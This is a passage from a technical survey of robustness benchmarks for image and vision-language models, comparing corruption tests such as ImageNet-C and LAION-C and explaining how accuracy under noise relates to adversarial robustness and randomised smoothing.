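Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested models on 1,000 real blurry photographs, which they collected by searching Flickr for ImageNet category names together with the word "blurry". *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and that DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. The set is small and covers only blur, but for blur, improvement on ImageNet-C did predict improvement on real photographs.

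A second test set, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects as paintings, embroidery, toys, tattoos and other forms. ImageNet's organisers had told annotators to leave such pictures out. The table gives error rates for the same 200 categories in ordinary photographs and in ImageNet-R. All rows except the last are for ResNet-50.

| Model or training | Error, photographs | Error, ImageNet-R |
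|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Pretraining on ten times more labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| Stylized images | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| Training against attacks | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 |

DeepAugment with AugMix, which did well on ImageNet-C, cut the error on artworks and toys by almost 11 points and barely changed the error on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as clear evidence that such methods can help with natural changes. Training against attacks gave the smallest gap between the two errors but the highest error on both kinds of image, much as in the video test.

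The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also tested these models on ImageNet-R and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination. They point out that models with extra training data did better still, by up to 29.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the best-known of those models was trained on images from Instagram, which is full of drawings and paintings, so its training data included the kind of picture in the test. The same objection now applies to ImageNet-C, because the training data of today's models also includes the kind of picture it tests.

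The gains are small or absent on two further test sets. One has photographs of shopfronts from Google Street View, which a model must sort into 20 types of business. The models trained on pictures from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and their error rates roughly doubled on pictures from France. No augmentation method helped much. French shops look different from North American ones, and learning to handle blur or odd textures doesn't teach a model what a French pharmacy looks like. The other set has photographs of clothes that vary in ways such as angle, zoom and how much is hidden. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* reports no benefit on this set from larger models, self-attention, augmentation or pretraining.

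Robustness to corruptions therefore seems to carry over to changes in texture and fine detail, but it does not carry over to changes in what the picture shows or in the camera's position.

### Real weather

Car cameras record real fog and snow, which can be compared with the artificial kind. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, using models that label every pixel of a street scene. All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of street photographs. They were tested on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of similar scenes photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow. For each pair of conditions, Agnihotri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' scores.

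| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The snow result is surprising because the artificial snow looks little like real snow. Artificial frost, a picture of ice laid over the scene, predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did. One reason may be that artificial fog covers near and distant objects equally, the fault that 3D Common Corruptions was meant to correct. The weak result for night is easier to explain, because the brightness corruption lightens a picture, while night darkens it.

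Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for comparing models, although not for every type of weather. The average correlation of 0.759 probably makes the benchmark look better than it is, because it compares raw scores, and a model that is better at labelling streets in general will tend to score higher on both tests. Taori and colleagues removed this effect before they arrived at 0.24. The raw correlation doesn't show how much would remain after the same correction.

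### LAION-C: distortions that the web does not contain

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar damage because models at the time learned from fairly clean photographs. A *web-scale model* learns from hundreds of millions or billions of images collected from the web, many of them blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images with captions, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures for all four groups. A good ImageNet-C score from a model like CLIP may therefore reflect training on similar images more than an ability to handle unfamiliar corruptions.

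Their replacement uses six distortions that are too artificial to be common on the web, each at five strengths.

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Mildest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | patches of other photographs with matching colours replace small tiles | tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | blocks slide sideways and the colour channels come apart | 4 blocks to 20 blocks |
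| Vertical lines | short slanted strokes redraw the picture | 224 columns to 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | squares, circles and stars cover the picture | 150 shapes to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | small squares cut from other photographs cover it | 100 squares to 1,200 squares |
| Luminance checkerboard | cells of a grid become lighter and darker in turn | 50 steps to 150–255 steps out of 255 |

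Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the test too. They excluded photographs that showed objects from two categories or needed special cultural knowledge. They then applied six distortions, each at five strengths, to 273 photographs per category, which produced 131,040 images.

#### How unfamiliar the images are

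To measure how far a test set is from LAION, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). An encoder, here one trained by the CLIP method, turns every image into a list of numbers called features. The distance then compares the features of two collections:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average features of the two collections, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are matrices that describe how the features vary together. Two collections with the same averages and the same variation have a distance of zero. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

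This supports the claim but doesn't prove it. FID compares whole collections of images, so LAION could still contain some mosaics and glitch art, and a few examples may be enough for a model to learn from. For that reason, Mintun and colleagues measured distance to the nearest training image. Li and colleagues also point to the lower scores on LAION-C, but a test can be harder just because its images contain less information.

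They tested the second possibility by taking a large vision transformer trained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuning it on more than 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose sharply on all six, from 19% to 90% under the strongest vertical lines, so most of the distorted images must still contain enough information for the right answer. Mosaic and stickers remained hard at full strength and may be close to impossible. The results don't show that the fine-tuned model is more robust in general, because it was trained on the same distortions used in the test.

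#### People and models

Li and colleagues tested 19 students, 58 vision models, and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on distorted pictures. The students sat in a dark cabin, saw each picture for two and a half seconds, and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised beforehand with other distortions and earned a bonus for good results. Each student saw 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five distortion strengths. Guessing would give about 6%.

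| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | Fine-tuned model, before | Fine-tuned model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

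The "best model" column takes the highest published result for each distortion and leaves out the fine-tuned model. Models and people are close on the first three distortions, and the models are far ahead on the other three. The largest EVA model averaged 67.5% over all six, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. In studies by Geirhos and colleagues less than ten years earlier, people did much better than networks on distortions the networks had not trained on.

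Even the mildest stickers hide about two-thirds of the object, and the strongest hide more than 90%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models win by naming the object from what remains of the background. Using the background this way is a real skill, but it would mislead a robot that had to recognise a boat on dry land.

They also measured whether models and people fail on the same pictures, using

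$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share one would expect by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agreed on 80%, $\kappa$ would be $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38. The values between models and people ran from about 0.15 to 0.45, so the models fail on rather different pictures from people. A user who sees a model do well on hard images cannot assume that it will also manage the easy ones.

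### Whether prior exposure matters

The case against using ImageNet-C to judge web-scale models is that much of a score can come from having seen similar corruptions in training. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) compares models trained on real photographs with models trained on computer-generated pictures. MoCo v3, trained on real photographs, correctly labelled 77% of clean images and 57% of images with shot noise. SynCLR, trained on generated pictures, correctly labelled 80% of clean images but only 43% with the same noise. The paper attributes SynCLR's larger drop to the lack of noisy and blurry pictures in generated collections, since real collections already contain them. This explanation fits the results, although generated pictures also differ from real ones in other ways.

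Someone choosing a model for a product could argue that none of this matters. If users send in blurred and compressed photographs, a model that has learned from millions of them is a good choice, and it would be odd to mark it down for that experience, since people also learn to see through rain by practice.

This answer seems right as long as the buyer knows which damage to expect, because training on damaged images mostly helps with the kinds of damage included in the training. In *GWMDriveVLA*, a benchmark for driving models, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a route planner on blurred and darkened camera images. The drop in score from those two corruptions shrank from 2.20 points to 0.38, on a scale of 100. The average drop under motion blur, JPEG compression and noise, which were absent from training, shrank by 0.61 points, almost entirely because of improvement on motion blur. A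 model trained on years of web pictures could likewise be excellent on JPEG artefacts and poor on a fault that only one new camera produces.

Prior exposure doesn't explain everything either. Li and colleagues ranked 40 models on both benchmarks and found a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.66. This is the share of model pairs in the same order on both lists minus the share in opposite order, so about 83% of pairs kept their order. Models that do well on ImageNet-C therefore tend to do well on distortions they probably weren't trained on. Either some of what they learned is general, or the better models are better at recognising objects in any condition.

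An ImageNet-C score is still useful evidence of how well a model handles noise, blur and compression, whatever its training data. It is weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar damage, because outsiders can rarely check what a web-scale model was trained on. LAION-C is a better test of unfamiliar damage, but it may not remain so, because its images have been public since 2025 and the fine-tuning result shows how quickly a model improves after training on such images.

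### Visible severity and difficulty

Many recent models answer questions about images instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these vision-language models, from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families. It used 42 types of image change at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in total. The questions came from MMBench, where the answer usually depends on looking closely, and MMMU-Pro, which has harder, university-style problems. The main averages cover nine of the models.

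On MMBench, a frosted-glass blur that people hardly notice lowered the models' scores by an average of 8.1 percentage points, while darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered them by 1.6. A separate breakdown for the Qwen family shows a 4.0-point loss from darkening, which is hard to reconcile with the lower average, but it also shows a larger loss from the mild blur, at 7.0 points. Upsampling and elastic stretching caused the largest losses. At full strength, upsampling lowered the nine models' scores by between 26 and 34 points.

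The table shows the average loss of the three InternVL models on MMBench, in percentage points.

| Change | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 1.6 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Shot noise | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Frosted glass blur | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Corruption benchmarks assume that stronger damage makes a picture harder to classify. The table shows two exceptions. Across corruption types, how bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to classify. For example, mild frosted glass did more harm than the strongest JPEG compression. Within a single type, stronger corruption can even do less harm than milder corruption, as it does for frosted glass.

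Saxena and colleagues suggest that the cause is how these models process an image. Most of them cut it into small square patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. Frosted glass and stretching move pixels around within a patch, while darkening leaves them in place. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by changing the patch size.

The reversal for frosted glass may have a simpler cause. The effect swaps neighbouring pixels and also smooths the picture, but Saxena and colleagues list only the amount of smoothing as a setting. If the swapping stays the same at all three levels, more smoothing would hide the jumbled pixels, and "high" would be gentler on a model that is sensitive to fine grain.

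Some of the other large losses also need careful interpretation. Upsampling is listed with an enlargement factor of up to 6. If the program also crops the enlarged picture to its original size, most of the scene is lost and no model could answer. Mirroring the picture lowered the score by 6.9 points and inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1, but the questions and correct answers stayed the same. A model asked which object is on the left, or what colour a car is, can then lose marks for correctly describing what it sees.

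The corruptions are also milder than in ImageNet-C. The strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the strongest JPEG compression uses quality 20, both of which fall between severities 1 and 2 of the older benchmark. Saxena and colleagues report that these models handle noise and compression well, but they tested only amounts that Hendrycks and Dietterich would have called mild.

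Saxena and colleagues counted a violation whenever a stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one, by any margin. They found violations in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. Many of these are probably noise. The MMBench sample has 869 questions, so a single answer is worth 0.12 points, and four out of five mild settings lowered a model's score by one point or less. When a change does almost nothing at any strength, the order is random. The rank correlation between severity and loss was 0.71 on MMBench, so stronger settings usually did more harm there, with a few important exceptions.

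Those exceptions matter most when a test skips some severities. The mCE averages over all five, so it still works if one of them is out of order. Testing only the middle or the worst severity doesn't show that milder damage is safe. An engineer who tried only heavy JPEG compression and deep darkness on these models would find small losses and miss the 8-point loss from mild blur.

Models still lost accuracy on corrupted images when they reasoned before answering. On MMBench, the smallest Qwen model lost about 1.9 points on average over all settings when it answered directly, and the next larger one lost 2.5. With step-by-step reasoning they lost 2.5 and 3.2 points, and versions trained to reason at length lost 1.8 and 3.0.

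### Changing ranks in a driving benchmark

Buyers often only want to know which of several models is best. Clean accuracy would be enough if corruption lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount. In their benchmark, Fu and colleagues tested this on 11 models that use camera images to plan a car's path for the next four seconds. A simulator scored each plan from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and comfort, over 12,146 scenes. They ranked the models on clean images and again under each of nine corruptions. The table shows how many of the 55 pairs of models changed order.

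| Corruption | Rank correlation with clean images | Pairs that swapped, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.85 | 4 |
| Overexposure | 0.85 | 4 |
| Darkening | 0.82 | 5 |
| Motion blur | 0.82 | 5 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.78 | 6 |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 8 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 10 |
| Rain | 0.60 | 11 |
| Snow | 0.38 | 17 |

The correlation is again Kendall's. Under snow, 38 pairs of models keep their order and 17 swap, which gives $(38-17)/55\approx 0.38$. The clean ranking therefore predicts the ranking under noise well but the ranking under snow poorly. Its correlation with the ranking by average over all nine corruptions is 0.78, so the average alone would not show how much snow changes the order.

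Some of the changes in rank mean little, because the five best earlier methods are within 0.83 points of each other on clean images and a small difference can reorder them. Others are large. AutoVLA fell from sixth on clean images, with 89.5 points, to last under snow, with 56.9. OneVL, seventh on clean images with 88.9, lost less than three points under snow and rose to second. Choosing AutoVLA over OneVL for its slightly better clean score would be a serious mistake for use in snowy places, if real snow affects these planners as artificial snow does. The evidence from Agnihotri and colleagues gives some support for that assumption, but they studied a different task.

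*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) reports a similar result for vision-language models that answer chemistry and mathematics questions about images. High accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict robustness to increasing blur, rotation, cropping or loss of contrast.

A model can also lose little under corruption because it relies less on its images. One version of a driving model called NoRD lost only 0.3 points on average under motion blur, JPEG compression and noise, less than any other model in the comparison. It was also the weakest on clean images, with 76.6 points. When Fu and colleagues replaced every camera image with plain grey, NoRD lost 18.6 points, while AutoVLA and their own baseline lost between 43 and 50. Part of NoRD's apparent robustness therefore comes from depending less on its cameras.

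Saxena and colleagues ran the same kind of check by removing the image. On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen model answered 31.5% of questions correctly with the image and about 24% without it. Across the 133 settings, its average accuracy was slightly higher on corrupted images than on clean ones.

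## Why accuracy under corruption does not bound worst-case accuracy

A model's average accuracy on corrupted images limits its worst-case accuracy in one direction only. Suppose an attacker may apply any corruption in a set $C$. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$,

$$\min_{c\in C}\mathbf 1\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbf 1\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

because the smallest of several numbers is never larger than their average. The same holds after averaging over all images. A model that labels 60% of the ImageNet-C images correctly will therefore get at most 60% right against an attacker who may choose among the same corruptions. It could get far fewer. If a model fails on just one of the 75 corrupted copies of each photograph, its average accuracy is 98.7%, but an attacker who knows which copy to use reduces it to zero.

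Accuracy under corruption does not set a minimum for worst-case accuracy. A model could label all 75 corrupted copies of every photograph correctly and still fail on one of the many versions the benchmark doesn't include. RobustBench lets an attacker move each colour value by up to 4 steps in either direction, which leaves up to nine choices for each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 image, so the number of permitted variants of one photograph can have more than 143,000 digits.

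Accuracy under corruption is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy only if the attacker is free to use the corruptions. Most corruptions change an image far more than the small budgets of adversarial tests allow. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C typically moves a colour value by 20 steps, so a model could fail on every noisy image and still, in principle, be perfect within RobustBench's limit of 4 steps. People who want to get a picture past a filter have no such limit, so any corruption that defeats the model is a successful attack for them.

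### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Logic alone can't establish how close the nearest error is likely to be. Ford and colleagues worked this out for Gaussian noise. They start with a clean image that the model labels correctly and assume that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from the image. They then add noise with standard deviation $s$ to every colour value.

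Only the part of the noise that points straight at the wall can carry the image across it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single random number with standard deviation $s$, however many colour values the image has. The model makes a mistake when that number exceeds $d$. Its error rate $m$ is therefore

$$m=\mathbb{P}(sZ>d)=\Phi(-d/s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$$

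where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that $Z$ is below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function. For error rates below one half, $\Phi^{-1}(m)$ is negative and $d$ is positive.

The full noise vector is much longer than its component toward the decision boundary. With $n$ colour values, its typical length is $s\sqrt n$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value. A 224-by-224 colour image has $n=150{,}528$, so $\sqrt n$ is about 388. At $s=0.08$, the mildest setting in ImageNet-C, the noise has length about 31. The table gives the distance to the nearest error for several error rates under this noise.

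| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 126 |
| One in a million | 0.38 | 82 |
| One in a billion | 0.48 | 65 |

Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance. A change of length 0.38, spread evenly over the image, moves each colour value by a quarter of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. An image file can't store quarter steps, but RobustBench allows a change of four full steps in every value, which has a length of 6.1.

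The gap comes from the number of dimensions. With $s=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away for an image of any size, but the length of the noise grows with the number of colour values. For a single pixel with three colour values, the noise would have a length of only 0.17, so the nearest error would be farther away than a typical noisy copy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the noise has a length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. The same effect explains why random noise had to be roughly 400 times as large as the computed change for the cauliflower photograph of Fawzi and colleagues.

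#### How flat the boundary is

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how much this matters. For each test image, they found the noise strength at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. They then looked for the closest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. For networks trained normally or with noise, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks deviated most, and its errors were somewhat farther away than predicted.

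PGD can miss the closest error, so the true distances may be shorter. When noise with $s=0.08$ was added to an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labeled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found one at 0.024. If the boundary in the direction of that last error were flat, the network would mislabel about 38% of the noisy copies of the photograph.

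Conversely, all of a model's errors could in theory lie at a distance of 30 or more from the clean image, which would then be safe from small changes despite a 1% error rate in noise. But the noisy copies would not be safe. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of them lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. This distance is largest when the region's boundary is flat. If a model mislabels 1% of noisy copies at $s=0.08$, most of the copies it labels correctly are therefore within about 0.19 of a mistake. This part of the argument needs no assumption about the network.

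Ford and colleagues calculate that, even with noise of 0.6, well above ImageNet-C's strongest setting, a model's error rate would have to fall below $10^{-15}$ to keep the nearest error more than 5 away, a distance at which images still look almost unchanged. Actual error rates are far higher. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.15 labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

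The formula also explains why the two kinds of training have unequal side effects. Increasing the distance to the nearest error from 0.19 to 0.38 cuts the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million. A small gain in adversarial robustness should therefore greatly reduce errors in noise, but even a huge reduction in those errors should make a model only slightly more robust to adversarial attacks.

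### Randomised smoothing

There is one way to turn accuracy in noise into a worst-case guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier $g$ from an ordinary one, $f$. To label an image, $g$ makes many noisy copies, lets $f$ label each of them, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=k\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

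Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer of $g$.

The proof rests on overlap. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and when the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds cover mostly the same images. The vote can't change much if most of the voters stay the same. To find out how much it can change, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible $f$ that still gives the winning label with probability $p_A$ on the original cloud. With two labels, it turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. On the shifted cloud it gives the winning label with probability

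$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

This is the same expression as Ford and colleagues', since $\Phi^{-1}(1-m)=-\Phi^{-1}(m)$, but here it applies to a vote over the network's labels for noisy copies of an image. Suppose a network labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph correctly at $\sigma=0.08$, and the other 1% all get the same wrong label. If the network's boundary is flat, it has an error at a distance of 0.19. The vote keeps the correct label under every change shorter than 0.19, whatever the shape of the boundary. This guarantee doesn't apply when the network is run once per image, as in ImageNet-C.

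Cohen and colleagues reported the following certified accuracies on ImageNet, where certified accuracy is the share of test images that $g$ labels correctly and for which the guarantee reaches the given length.

| Length of the change | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Best noise strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
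| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. A change of length 1.0 can move one colour value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Even the last row is below 6.1, the largest length RobustBench's limit allows, and fog or heavy blur changes an image by much more than 6.1. The program also has to estimate $p_A$ and $p_B$ from random samples, so each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, which the user can make as small as desired by using more copies.

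An ImageNet-C score can't replace these estimates because the guarantee depends on how often the network is right on many noisy copies of the same photograph, and ImageNet-C has only one copy of each photograph per noise type and severity. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the network is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every photograph, which would give each photograph a modest guarantee of about $1.28\,\sigma$. It could also mean that the network is always right on nine photographs out of ten and always wrong on the tenth, so that the nine have very large guarantees and the tenth has none.

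### Training for one kind of robustness and testing the other

Experiments on object classifiers fit the unequal relationship that the noise formula suggests, though results vary by corruption. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet pictures into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. One network trained on ten common alterations, including noise, blur, rotation and lower contrast. Others trained on attacked images, with pixel values changed by up to about 13 out of 255. The table shows the share of clean accuracy each network kept. The transfer attack came from a different type of network, VGG.

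| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on ten alterations | Training on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Average of all ten alterations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| PGD, transfer attack | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| PGD, white-box attack | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

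Training on the ten alterations made the network much more accurate on all of them but gave it almost no protection against attacks. The network in the middle column performs almost the same as the attack-resistant one on noise and blur, so a test made up of only those alterations would not show that a white-box attacker would leave the first with 1% of its accuracy and the second with 42%.

Training on attacks left the network's average score over the ten alterations in this test unchanged at 0.85. Laugros and colleagues conclude that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions are independent, but the scores for individual alterations don't support that. Training on attacks raised the noise and blur scores by 0.14 and 0.16 and lowered the contrast and brightness scores by 0.12 and 0.07. These changes happen to cancel in the average. ImageNet-C gives more weight to noise and blur,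 so the same changes could well produce a higher average there.

#### Why fog and contrast get worse

Yin and colleagues give the same explanation as they do for training on noise, which is that the network learns to rely less on fine detail (high frequencies) and more on broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies). This should raise accuracy on noise and blur and lower it on fog and low contrast. Their CIFAR-10-C results largely follow this pattern.

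| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

Under the strongest contrast reduction, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. The attack-resistant network has better average accuracy than the ordinary network but a worse mean Corruption Error (mCE), at 108 against the ordinary network's baseline of 100. The ordinary network makes so few mistakes on brightened images that the attack-resistant network's Corruption Error there is about 255. Whether training on attacks helps with corruptions can therefore depend on which score is used.

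To test the explanation more directly, Yin and colleagues added wave patterns of equal strength to the test images, one at a time. The ordinary network made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. The attack-resistant network did far better at high frequencies and worse at the very lowest. But frequency can't be the full explanation. When they trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy under the strongest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they carry most of the content of natural images.

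Their work also addresses the idea of defeating attacks by removing fine detail, for instance with JPEG compression. Attacks on an ordinary network contain more fine detail than natural images. But the network is also sensitive to lower frequencies, so an attacker who knows about the compression can search for an attack at those frequencies instead. Some single wave patterns cut accuracy on ImageNet below 10% while people could still recognise the pictures. These patterns have a smaller norm than ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severity 3, and making them requires no access to the network's parameters.

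#### The size of the training attacks

Researchers disagreed about whether training on adversarial examples improves accuracy on the corruption benchmarks. Ford and colleagues found that it helped on CIFAR-10-C, but Rusak and colleagues found that the usual form of this training could greatly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and low contrast. Training on universal patterns, which are the same for every image, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 22.2% to 23.1%.

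Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that earlier studies had used existing attack-resistant networks without adjusting the perturbation budget. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different budgets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual budget of 8/255. The larger budget lowers accuracy on clean images so much that the losses outweigh the gains. When they instead limited the Euclidean length of the attack to 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to 83.4%, although the corruptions in that benchmark change an image by roughly ten times that length.

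The benefit was much smaller on larger images. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, adversarial training raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%, compared with 59.3% for the full AugMix method. Kireev and colleagues did slightly better by attacking the network's internal activations as well as the image during training. Adding this to AugMix raised accuracy to 61.1%. They chose each method's settings using the test corruptions, which could inflate the results, but report that the validation corruptions led to the same choices.

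Random noise can be a poor substitute for attacks in training. In high dimensions, nearly all noise of a given strength has about the same length, so the network trains on images near the surface of a sphere around each original and rarely on images inside it. A network trained only on images with noise of strength 0.05 was most accurate at almost exactly that strength and less accurate with weaker noise. Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixed this and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Attacks can be any size up to the allowed limit, so training on them also protects against smaller perturbations.

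The comparison of budgets suggests that corruption scores are a poor guide to choosing a secure model. Robustness to attacks doesn't extend far beyond the budget used in training, so the network trained at 8/255 should be the safest of the three against an attack of that size. Yet it has the lowest score on CIFAR-10-C, just below the ordinary network, which has no protection against attacks.

#### Defences that failed

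Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence published in 2018, trains a network to produce similar scores for an image and an attacked copy of it. Other researchers soon found attacks that defeated it. Hendrycks and Dietterich still tested it on Tiny ImageNet-P, the 64-pixel version of their test of how steady a network's predictions are from frame to frame. It reduced a ResNet-50's flip probability by 41%, with improvements under noise, blur, weather and digital changes. They argue that this benefit alone makes the method worth keeping. A network can therefore become much steadier under ordinary changes and still be vulnerable to attack.

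Ford and colleagues proposed accuracy in noise as a quick check on new defences, because it is much easier to measure than adversarial robustness. They tested several ImageNet defences that others had already broken, including JPEG compression, fewer colour levels and random resizing. These defences had only made gradients useless to the attacker, without removing the errors. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so the check would have exposed them all.

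Failing this check is a reason to doubt a defence, but passing it proves little. Adversarial Logit Pairing did well on a similar test and was still broken. A robust defence can also fail the check. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which turns every pixel black or white, resists small changes, yet in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 it scored 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

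### Corruptions optimised against the model

In all these comparisons, the attacks are faint patterns and the corruptions are visible damage. Networks might be weak only against faint patterns and withstand visible damage even in the worst case. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) tested this possibility with ImageNet-UA (for "unforeseen adversaries"), a benchmark in which an attacker controls the details of corruption-like changes.

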